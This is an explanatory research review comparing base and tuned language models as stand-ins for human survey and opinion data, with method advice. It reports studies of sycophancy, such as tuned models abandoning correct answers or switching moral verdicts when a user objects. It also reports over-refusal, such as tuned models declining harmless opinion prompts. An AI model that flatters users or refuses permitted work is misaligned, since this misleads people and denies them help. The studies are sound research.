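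The design may have somewhat overstated the base models' influence. To save computing power, the researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A base model's biases are more likely to survive this lighter tuning. The researchers checked that their tuned models gained at least 85% as much on a general knowledge test as the developers' own versions had. But the tuned models' biases, averaged over three training runs, correlated only moderately with those of the developers' versions, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The best evidence against this objection is that the same grouping appeared in fully tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The comparison is also limited because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so "pretraining" in the researchers' conclusion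 covers everything about the base model.

The tuning route mattered more in a study of whether models yield to pressure. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages on 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then added a message from a user who disagreed. They measured how much more likely the model was to switch its verdict after that message than after a neutral remark.

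Two models tuned by different developers from the Llama 3.1 8B base reacted very differently to the peanuts. The user's opinion raised the probability of switching from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's Instruct model. The tuning route also mattered a great deal in predicting the behavior of Tülu 3 8B, a third model from the same base. After Huang and Cai accounted for its answers without pressure, Tülu 3's preference-tuned checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which accounts would sway the final model. A model tuned from the same base by another route removed only 19%.

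These results are compatible with those of Itzhak and colleagues, who compared broad patterns across many biases. Huang and Cai compared individual questions after removing what a model's unpressured answers could predict, which was most of the pattern on moral accounts. A base model may set a model's general tendencies, while the tuning route determines which questions bring them out. Two assistants built on the same base are therefore not interchangeable as proxies, even if their average scores match.

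### Value differences in reward models

Researchers can also swap the starting model of a reward model, which developers make by training a language model further on raters' choices. If those choices fully determined the scores, changing the starting model would not change the scores.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models inherit value biases from their base models. They had ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "capability", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". These preferences reversed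 when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the models were not just favouring familiar words. In an earlier comparison of two models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and the same roughly 77,000 preferences. The gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In a separate series trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences, more data reduced the difference, and about 100,000 preferences largely removed it. But a gap between models based on Qwen and those based on either Llama or Gemma remained after 100,000, and another developer's pair of models still differed strikingly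 after more than 630,000. That developer used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may explain why the difference lasted.

The starting points were instruction-tuned models, so the inherited values could have come from instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that the pretrained versions assigned to the same words, and found the same split. This makes pretraining the more likely source, though a correlation between two stages does not prove that the later stage inherited its values from the earlier one.

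Reward models often serve as judges, and two trained on the same people's choices may still disagree because they were built on different base models. The finding also complicates the tilting formula for preference tuning, which treats the reward and the earlier model's probabilities as separate terms. If a developer builds the reward model and the earlier model from the same base, the base's leanings can enter through both terms.

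### Instruction data in pretraining

The studies so far treat a base model as having had no assistant training. That is fair for GPT-2, but many developers now end pretraining with *mid-training*, a shorter run on a selected mix of text that can include the same kind of examples as instruction tuning.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the successor to OLMo 2, lists the contents of the model's 100-billion-token mid-training mix. Flan makes up 5.0% and the instruction-tuning examples for Tülu 3 another 1.1%. At least 8% more is synthetic reasoning, including traces from models such as Gemini and QwQ. The Olmo 3 base model has therefore learned to predict billions of tokens written by other models, as well as some of the examples its developers used to turn an earlier base model into an assistant.

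OLMo 2's pretraining also included instruction data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a specialised mix called Dolmino late in pretraining, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan instruction data in that mix. The first checkpoint in Jang and colleagues' series, with its distance of 0.236, had therefore already learned from instructions before what its developers call instruction tuning began.

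We know about these cases because the developers published their data. Other base models may have been trained on similar material that outsiders can't check for. Ordinary web pages collected since late 2022 can also include text that people copied from chatbots.

Refusals are one sign of assistant-like behavior in a model. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to chat models made from them, counting a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models, and both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. Readers pointed out that the report on Qwen2, the successor to one of the tested models, mentions instruction data in pretraining. They also noted that the developers of Gemma 2, which was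 among the tested models, had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. If the filtering removed examples of people complying with dangerous requests, refusal would be the more common response in the remaining data.

However, one of the base models, LLaMA 1 7B, also refused about half of the harmful requests, even though its web data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long, moralistic explanations. In ordinary writing, people also refuse to help with crimes, and the prompt labelled the speaker as an assistant, a role in which a refusal is a reasonable prediction. A base model's refusal is therefore weak evidence of contamination by itself. Wording like "As an AI" is stronger evidence, because few people would write it about themselves.

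### Whether base models flatter users

Researchers disagree about whether base models also show *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. Sycophancy matters for preference proxies whenever a prompt reveals the user's views. The dispute centres on a test in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on a contested question. A model that ignored the user's views would agree with them about half the time.

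*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises conflicting results on whether base models are already sycophantic. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with the user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A 2023 rerun of the test's language-research questions found little or no such agreement in OpenAI's base models, and only some of the company's later tuned models clearly agreed with the user. Perez had scored how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one, while the rerun averaged that answer's probability, but switching to Perez's method did not remove the difference.

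Newer base models fall between these two results. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran the opinion test on three open models at each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the user.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
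| Tülu 3 8B (from Llama 3.1) | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Preference tuning raised the score here by 7.2 points for Tülu 3, but by only 2.2 for OLMo 3 and not at all for SmolLM3. Many people blame this stage for flattery, since raters like to hear that they are right. OLMo 3's largest increase came instead from the final reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which rewards correct answers and gives no obvious reason to agree with a user's politics. Across three sycophancy tests and three models, preference tuning raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average.

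This does not rule out raters' influence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other models, which had themselves been preference-tuned, wrote much of the instruction data. Raters' preference for agreement could have entered through that data, as it may have with text-davinci-002. The theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also allows for mixed results. It predicts that preference tuning increases flattery if agreeing replies are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring replies before that tuning, which depends on the model and the reward.

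Part of the dispute comes from using one name for two behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. They either put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, or let the model answer and then objected. Every base model moved toward a claim in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as usually wrong. After tuning, the order of the claims by how far they moved the models was almost the same.

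When the user only objected, however, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers. At the same level of certainty, every tuned model gave up correct answers more often than its base did. This suggests that models learn to defer to claims in pretraining and to give in to bare objections in tuning.

Results from Yang and colleagues seem to contradict this. When users pushed back, base models abandoned correct answers more often than the final models did. But the users also offered arguments, appeals to authority and citations, so the base models may have been responding to those rather than to the disagreement itself. Many of the base models' replies were also malformed, and a judge model had to interpret the rest.

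Yao and colleagues also identify a problem with any matched comparison that counts changed answers. Suppose a claim shifts the log odds by 2 toward a wrong answer. A base model whose correct answer leads by 1 will switch, while a tuned model whose correct answer leads by 4 will not. The tuned model appears less easily influenced, although the claim moved both by the same amount. In their experiments, tuning made the typical lead two to twenty times as large. To avoid mistaking a larger lead for resistance to influence, a researcher should report how far the probabilities moved as well as how many answers changed.

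### Which way contamination biases a comparison

If a base model has already learned some of what tuning teaches, comparing it with its tuned version will usually understate the effect of assistant training. Suppose a model trained only on human writing would answer yes 60% of the time, instruction data in mid-training raises this to 70%, and later tuning raises it to 90%. Comparing the base and tuned models would show an effect of 20 points, but all the assistant-style training together added 30. If mid-training had already raised the share to 90%, the comparison would show no effect, and a researcher might attribute the answer to ordinary human writing.

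Instruction data in a base model's training can make the effect of later tuning look smaller than it is. If Flan had already narrowed OLMo 2's draws, the true rise would be larger than the measured one from 0.236 to 0.442. A difference between such a base model and its tuned version is therefore still evidence that later tuning had an effect. Comparisons with GPT-2 usually carry the opposite risk, because GPT-2's weakness can make tuning appear responsible for differences it did not cause.

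The comparison can also overstate the effect of tuning if the early data and the later tuning shift answers in opposite directions. If reasoning traces from another company's model had lowered the share of yes answers from 60% to 50%, tuning that raised it to 90% would appear to have an effect of 40 points rather than 30. Instruction data may also help a base model understand the question. Its answers might then come closer to people's for reasons unrelated to their preferences, which would make the later tuning look more harmful.

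This is a problem when a researcher uses the base model to represent what a machine would learn from human writing alone. A researcher who wants to know what Meta's tuning did to Llama 3.1 can still compare the released base and tuned models, whatever the base model was trained on.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result, as it does for OLMo 3 7B. Huang and Cai found that, at the end of the model's main pretraining stage, a user's disagreement increased its probability of switching its moral verdict by 0.24. The increase was 0.59 two thousand steps into mid-training, by which point the training data included instruction data, and 0.54 in the released base model. Tuning the base model into the Instruct version reduced this effect by at most 0.15. The Instruct model therefore yields less to users than the released base model does, but more than the checkpoint from before mid-training.

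The instruction data may not be the whole explanation, since reasoning traces and other new material were added at the same time. Other models do not follow this pattern. Apertus v1 8B had instruction-style text in its pretraining mix but yielded little until instruction tuning, when the figure rose from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from the first checkpoint its developers released.

If a model's developers have published intermediate checkpoints, as OLMo 2's did by the thousand, a researcher can add the last one before mid-training as a second baseline. This earlier checkpoint will be less capable, so it needs the same easy control questions as GPT-2. OLMo 3's checkpoint from this stage switched its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark, which suggests that its verdicts reflected hardly any stable preference. If the earlier checkpoint passes the control questions and agrees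 with the released base model, mid-training is unlikely to explain the base model's answer. Chatbot text in the main pretraining data could still explain it, and testing for that requires an older model such as LLaMA 1.

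## Putting the same question to a base model and a tuned model

The same prompt tests a base model and the tuned model made from it differently, because a base model, such as GPT-2, may follow a question with another question instead of answering it. Similarly, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, point out that a base model given instructions is likely to write more instructions.

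The researcher could rewrite the question as an unfinished sentence, such as "When they asked me about spending more on railways, I said". This suits the base model but may handicap the tuned one. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, every stage of tuning relies on a *chat template*, which adds special tokens that separate messages and identify the speaker. An unfinished sentence without the template is unlike the input the tuned model was tuned on. No format suits both models equally, so researchers need to measure how much the format affects the answers.

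### The two-by-two format check

They can do this by asking each model the question twice, once in plain text and once in the chat format. The table uses made-up percentages of yes answers to show three patterns that the four results could follow.

| Base, plain | Base, chat | Tuned, plain | Tuned, chat | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 85 | 85 | Tuning changed the answer in both formats. |
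| 60 | 85 | 60 | 85 | The format changed the answer, and tuning made no difference. |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 85 | Tuning changed the answer only inside the chat format. |

Many studies test each model only in its usual format, which gives 60 for the base model and 85 for the tuned one in all three rows. Only the two middle columns distinguish the explanations. In the third row, tuning is still responsible because the chat format has no effect on the base model, but someone using the tuned model as a proxy could avoid the effect by prompting it in plain text.

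Real results will usually be mixed. If the base model scores 60 in plain text and 65 in the chat format, and the tuned model scores 75 and 85, then tuning adds 15 points in plain text and 20 in the chat format, and the researcher should report both. The base model's result in the chat format is often the least reliable, since the model may have seen few such templates in pretraining. If it writes nonsense in that format, only the plain-text comparison is usable, and that comparison may put the tuned model at a disadvantage.

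Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested all four combinations of model and format in a study of games. The base models kept their advantage whenever both models used the same format. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how closely Qwen2.5 models follow a reference ranking. The tuned model followed it more closely than its base at every size, both in plain text and in the chat template, but the template greatly increased the margins for the tuned 3B and 7B models. So the direction of a difference between base and tuned models may be more reliable than its size.

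The chat template can also make a tuned model's answers less varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models nine writing tasks, with and without their templates. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. When one model wrote 1,024 random news items, the plain prompt produced stories about sport, health and politics, while the stories written with the template were overwhelmingly about science. Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones restored only a little variety, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it. A "plain" version of a survey should therefore leave out speaker labels as well as special tokens.

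Yun and colleagues tested tuned models but not base models, so their results cover only half of the comparison. They do show that some of the narrowing researchers find in tuned models depends on a choice the researcher made.

### Stating an assigned opinion

Lyman and colleagues tested six matched pairs of base and tuned models, covering two sizes each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, plus Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each prompt assigned the model an identity and an attitude to a group, and stopped where an opinion should follow. For example, a prompt might make the model a Democrat who dislikes Republicans and end with "When asked my opinion on Republicans I reply:". The identities covered gender, race, religion, sexuality and party, with favourite colour as a control. Each of the 12 models completed 450 prompts once, for a total of 5,400 completions.

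GPT-4o then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each completion. On a sample of 450, three human coders had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.75, which measures agreement beyond chance. Adding GPT-4o as a fourth coder gave 0.73, so GPT-4o was about as reliable as another person.

| Behaviour | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the task | 2% | Up to ten times the base rate |
| Moralises about the opinion | About 1% | About 40% with the identical prompt |
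| Comments as an AI assistant | Under 1% | About two thirds, or almost a quarter with the strongest instruction |
| Agrees with the assigned attitude | Nearly 80% | Almost 20 points lower |
| Is negative about the group | About a third | About 9% |

The tuned models received each prompt in three versions. The first was identical to the base models' prompt, the second began with a request to complete the sentence, and the third also told the model not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant. The last two rows of the table use the third version. It greatly reduced the assistant commentary, but counting only the commentary would overstate its success, because the tuned models refused more often when they had instructions. Lyman and colleagues suggest that a model told not to comment may refuse instead.

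A third of the prompts assigned a dislike of the group, so a model that followed every prompt would be negative about a third of the time, as the base models were. The tuned models did worse than the base models mainly on these prompts. The two performed much more similarly when the prompt assigned a liking for the group, and the tuned models did slightly better when it assigned a neutral attitude.

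Tuning doesn't seem to interfere only with sensitive topics. Prompts about political parties showed almost no gap between the base and tuned models in how often they gave an opinion or kept to the assigned attitude. Prompts about favourite colours produced some of the largest gaps, because tuned models often declined to give an opinion about people who like orange. Another 5,400 completions came from prompts about cargo shorts instead of a group of people. The gaps there were much smaller, and the tuned models were slightly more likely than the base models to give an opinion.

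The base models never received the added instructions, so the last two rows of the table compare models that differed in both tuning and prompt. The figures for moralising don't have this problem because they come from identical prompts. The study also had no human answers to compare with. Someone who dislikes a group may not admit it when asked, so a model that always states the dislike it was assigned follows its instructions but doesn't necessarily answer as a real person would.

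### Four words for each party

The second study by Lyman and colleagues did have human data. In a survey published in 2019, Americans gave four words to describe supporters of each main party. The 12 models did the same task in place of each of 1,322 respondents, given that person's ideology, party, socio-economic status, age and gender. The researchers gave the base models these details in first-person sentences. For the tuned models, they used the second person and added an instruction to list four words as that person.

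This time fewer than 0.1% of replies were refusals, and the base models had more trouble with the task. Five of them gave four words but kept writing. Mistral 7B, for example, added more facts about the respondent, and the larger Llama 3 usually went on to describe the other party. The smaller Gemma 2 nearly always stopped after one word. Four of the tuned models wrote exactly four words. The tuned Mixtral explained each choice, and the smaller tuned Gemma 2 usually gave a single word. Lyman and colleagues left out both versions of the smaller Gemma 2 and had GPT-4o extract the first four words from the other models' replies.

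Tuned models mentioned social groups less often than base models, which brought them closer to the human respondents. They were also more positive and less negative than base models, but tuning overcorrected, and people's answers lay between the two. Tuning moved the models further from people in how extreme their words were. The human respondents and the base models both used negative and extreme words more often about Republicans than about Democrats. Tuning greatly reduced this difference. A developer might want that in a chatbot, but it misrepresents how Americans describe the parties.

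Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither base nor tuned models are always better, and neither matched the human answers closely in this study. They recommend first checking that a model can do the task, which needs no human data, and then comparing its answers with at least a small human sample. Their own results support testing each task separately, because refusals were common among tuned models in the first study but almost absent in the second, even though both studies used the same models and similar topics.

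### Reading the answer

Researchers can read a model's answer from the probabilities of the first token, from the probability of a whole continuation, or from the text it writes. Each method can fail, and may fail more often for one model than for the other.

Suppose a model's next token is "yes" with probability 0.30 and "no" with probability 0.10. Normalising these, by dividing each by their sum of 0.40, gives 75% yes. But the other 60% of the probability is on words such as "Well" or "As", which could lead to either answer or to none. If they all led to yes, the model would answer yes 90% of the time, and if none did, only 30%. A second model that gives "yes" 0.72 and "no" 0.24 also comes out at 75%, but its actual share must be between 72% and 76%. The two normalised scores are identical, even though the first is a nearly useless estimate of how often the model would answer yes.

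Each model's total probability on valid answers is therefore worth reporting. Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models if either one's total averaged less than 80%. Even with a total of 80%, a normalised score of 75% could correspond to anything from 60% to 80%, depending on how the remaining 20% is divided among the valid answers.

For tuned models, the first token is often a poor guide to what the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the model's written answer on 414 opinion questions. The two differed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and as few as 13% for the largest. Many of the mismatches were refusals, since a model can favour a letter at the first token and then write that it has no opinions, but a considerable number occurred when the model did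 answer.

Telling the model to begin with a letter usually reduced the mismatch, but showing it an example often increased it. When the example ended with the answer C, the largest Llama 2 chat model's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction without an example. This complicates comparisons with base models, which often need examples to follow the format. A researcher can limit the problem by varying the example answers and giving both models the same examples in at least one comparison.

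Base models often write unusable answers, so their token probabilities remain useful. Tuned models write readable answers, which *Look at the Text* (2024) found more robust than their first-token probabilities. The best way to extract an answer may therefore differ between the two models, as the best prompt does.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of getting survey answers from language models, using 32 million generated answers to political surveys from the US and Germany. Methods based on token probabilities did poorly. Across four versions of the answer list, which changed the labels and reversed the order, the largest models' first-token answers agreed at a kappa of only 0.27. Agreement was 0.74 when the software allowed only valid options in a fixed format, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own reply.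 Having the model describe a distribution of answers for each respondent consistently matched the spread of answers within demographic groups well. On the 2025 German election survey, this method reduced the total variation distance by about 0.30 compared with first-token probabilities.

Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities, but all ten of their models were tuned, so the advice may not hold for base models. Allowing only valid options also has a drawback when comparing models, because it hides how often each model would have produced something else.

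Scoring a whole continuation, as researchers do with GPT-2, avoids relying on one token but introduces the problems of length and common phrases. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found another difficulty. The researchers gave models a sentence about a girl who "had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", either after learning that she had dressed up as a canary or after an unhelpful remark that she was cute. The helpful context raised the probability of the key word, such as "beak", in 90% to 99% of cases, but raised the probability of the whole sentence in only 76% to 84%. Once the odd word had appeared, the models gave the tail a higher probability. When the answer depends on one word, scoring that word is better than scoring everything after it.

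Written answers are the closest to what a user would see, but researchers have to sort them into categories. In tests by Wang and colleagues, simple text matching sorted 55% of replies correctly, while a model trained on about 1,000 labelled replies sorted 99% correctly. Refusals need their own category. If a tuned model gives 30 yeses, 20 noes and 50 refusals, dropping the refusals leaves 60% yes. That is the same share as a base model that gives 60 yeses and 40 noes, even though the tuned model refused half the time.

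### When the method decides which model does better

The MIT study also tested base and tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with about 7 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences and also asked the models directly about plausibility. The table gives Mistral's accuracy on pairs in which both participants are living beings.

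| Method | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the sentences' probabilities | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Ask which of the two is more plausible | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Ask for a rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Define plausibility, then ask yes or no | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ask yes or no without a definition | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Guessing would score 0.25 in the last row and 0.50 in the others. Tuning lowered Mistral's score under the first method and raised it a lot under the second. With the best method for each, the two versions score almost the same, 0.82 and 0.84, compared with 0.95 for people.

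Falcon and MPT performed at chance on every direct question, but did well when tested on the probabilities they assigned to sentences. The same could happen with preferences, so researchers who ask only direct questions might conclude that tuning gave a model a preference when it had only trained the model to report one it already had.

### Option order and labels

The labels on multiple-choice answers can also bias the responses of both base and tuned models. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They found that many models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. The tendency was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

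They illustrate it with a question about whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months.

| Order of options | Probability of A | Probability of B | Yes, after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is yes, B is no | 0.82 | 0.11 | 88% |
| A is no, B is yes | 0.80 | 0.15 | 16% |
| Average of the two | | | 52% |

Most people answer no. Using only the first answer order, the model would seem to represent a population in which nearly everyone has just had a baby. Averaging over the orders removes the bias toward A, but in this case it leaves almost no preference for either answer.

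After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders of the answer choices, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, whatever the model's size. Most of the apparent differences between base models came from the answer labels. Tuned models' answers still varied more from question to question, but tuning did not consistently bring them closer to the census figures, except among the larger models. Even the GPT-4 version that came closest to the census was nearer to an even split on 19 of the 25 questions.

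A model that always answers 50/50 can seem to imitate human diversity well, even though its answers don't depend on the question. If people divide 60/40, it is only 0.10 away in total variation distance, while a tuned model that answers 95/5 is 0.35 away. On a question that people answer 95/5, the 50/50 model would be 0.45 away. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain an earlier finding that base models' opinions were closest to those of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, the income, ideological and religious groups whose answers are most evenly divided.

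Despite these results, base models may contain information about how people would answer. If a model picks A almost regardless of the content, averaging over the orders must give roughly 50%, even if the model would have done well at completing a sentence without lettered options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to answer lettered questions. They found similar patterns with several other prompts, but their conclusions are about multiple-choice surveys.

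Models tended to favour options later in the list, rather than the first, in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026). Reversing the answer scale for half of the samples moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. People are also sensitive to order, though usually only modestly. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) recommends randomising the model's options in the same way as the human survey, if that survey randomised them, and comparing the size of the order effect in the model and in people.

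### Human response biases

A good proxy would presumably share people's sensitivity to wording. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions, collecting 50 answers to each question. Some pairs differed in ways known to influence people. For example, people tend to agree with a question that begins "Wouldn't you agree", and they respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow". Other pairs differed only by typos or scrambled letters, which should not change people's answers.

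None of the nine models reproduced all five of the human biases tested, and typos or scrambled letters significantly changed every model's answers. The base version of Llama 2 70B behaved most like people, but misspellings still shifted its answers in tests for three of the five biases.

Changes of wording affected the answers of the three Llama 2 base models more than those of their chat versions. This greater sensitivity was not always more humanlike, because on the questions about forbidding and allowing, all three base models' answers shifted strongly in the opposite direction to people's. Misspellings affected the chat versions more. In the 29 comparisons where both versions' answers changed significantly, the chat model's changed more in 23, and its changes were 81% larger on average. Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the differences to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but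 the chat models had also undergone instruction tuning.

They also found that how well a model matched people's overall opinions did not predict whether it shared their biases. Two versions of GPT-3.5 matched the opinions almost equally well but reacted very differently to the changes in wording. Later evidence gives further reason not to assume that models share human biases. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a test with nearly 38,000 question variations in which models leaned toward "no" in English, whereas people lean toward "yes". In the paper's own results, the direction of the bias depended on the model.

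### A procedure for the comparison

The following steps assume that the researcher has a matched pair and a set of questions with human answers.

1. Write each question both as an unfinished passage and as a request. Keep the backstory, the options and the grammatical person the same, so that "I am a farmer" in one version does not become "You are a farmer" in the other. Settle the wording on practice questions that will not count toward the results.
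2. Try some easy questions whose answers the backstory makes obvious, such as how a committed Democrat voted. If a model fails these in one format, exclude that combination or improve the prompt before going on.
3. Run a sample of the real questions in all four combinations of model and format. If the difference between the models reverses when the format changes, report the reversal and do not attribute the difference to tuning alone.
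4. Choose one main way of reading answers for both models, and a second as a check. For token probabilities, record the total on valid answers and set a minimum in advance. For written answers, count refusals, moralising and unusable replies separately, and check the sorting by hand on replies from both models.
5. Present the options in several orders and, if they have labels, move the labels too. Save the results for each order, because an average of 50% could come from a model that is evenly divided or from one that always picks A.
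6. Repeat some questions with a few typos. If these move the answers as much as tuning appears to, the difference between the models is too fragile to interpret.
7. Run the full set, then measure each model's distance from the human answers. Include an even split as a third competitor. A base model that beats the tuned model but not the even split has not shown that it knows anything about people's preferences.

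## What comparisons with human data have found

Neither base nor tuned models are consistently better at predicting people, and Lyman and colleagues found the same in a small study. In larger studies, base models have been better at imitating individual survey respondents and at predicting responses in psychology experiments and moves in repeated games. Tuned models have usually been better at estimating what percentage of people hold a view, and sometimes at predicting one-off choices. The studies used different methods to question and score the models, which explains some of their disagreement.

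### Whose opinions the models reflect

The early evidence came from opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls into a test called OpinionQA. They gave it to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models, and used the probabilities of the option letters as each model's answer distribution. They compared these distributions with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups.

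Most survey options have an order, so the researchers used the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of answers from "a great deal" to the next option adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them three options along adds 0.3. The researchers divided the distance by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. The table gives some of their scores by political ideology.

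| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.767 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| j1-grande (listed as base) | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.788 |

davinci matched very conservative and liberal Americans about equally well, while text-davinci-003 matched liberals better by 0.06. Tuned models also leaned toward educated and wealthy people. However, text-davinci-003 matched liberals worse than davinci did, so it had moved away from every ideological group, and least from liberals. It often put nearly all its probability on one view, for example giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

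A model can score well on OpinionQA just by spreading its answers evenly. If people split 40/30/20/10 across four ordered options, a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.83, while a model that always picks the most popular option scores 0.67. Base models often spread their answers this way, as they did on the census questions, so their higher scores are weak evidence that they had learned what Americans think. The results are better evidence that the tuned models' answers had narrowed and leaned toward those of liberals.

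These results don't isolate the effect of tuning, because davinci and the later text-davinci models differ in other ways too. The two AI21 models look more comparable, and the change between them is much smaller, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may also have had instruction tuning. The political lean also varied by topic, with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both expressing conservative views on religion, so a researcher couldn't correct the answers by shifting them all to the right by the same amount. Asking the models to answer as members of a particular group usually improved the match with that group, but only modestly.

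### Answering as a person or describing the public

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three matched pairs of models, using both ways of getting a distribution. The questions were 59 four-option items from a 2019 Pew survey about economic inequality. The models had to reproduce the answers of the general public and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

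When answering as a person, a model replied to each question 100 times in its own words without seeing the options, and a judge model matched each reply to an option. When describing the distribution, the model saw the options and gave a percentage for each. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers over the seven conditions.

| Model pair | Answering as a person, base → tuned | Describing the distribution, base → tuned |
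|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 → 0.458 | 0.236 → 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 → 0.372 | 0.278 → 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 → 0.427 | 0.223 → 0.185 |
| Uniform guess (25% for each option) | 0.271 | 0.271 |

When models answered as a person, the base model was closer to people than its tuned version in all 21 comparisons. The tuned models repeated themselves more, with 8 to 14 times as much overlap in word pairs between one reply and the next.

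However, the base models were closer to people than a uniform guess was in only 11 of the 21 comparisons. All three beat the uniform guess for Democrats and for the very liberal, and none did for Republicans or the very conservative. This is partly because Democrats and the very liberal gave more lopsided answers, which a uniform guess matches less well. The base models did better on Wasserstein distance, beating the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons. So even when they chose the wrong option, it tended to be near the right one.

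Although the base models understated the differences between groups, they also ranked those differences more accurately than the tuned models, which exaggerated them. Grief-Albert and colleagues ranked the 15 possible pairs of groups by how far apart their answers were, for people and for each model. The base models' rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.61 to 0.75, and the tuned models' rankings at 0.35 to 0.59. With only six groups, these correlations are rough estimates.

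Tuned models were mostly better at describing the distribution. They had the lower total variation distance in 14 of the 21 comparisons, though the two 7B models were about even overall. In all three pairs, however, the base model described very conservative people better. The tuned OLMo 3 7B was better than its base by 0.06 at describing the general public, but worse by 0.10 at describing very conservative people. Perhaps tuning made the models caricature that group more, but three pairs are too few to be sure.

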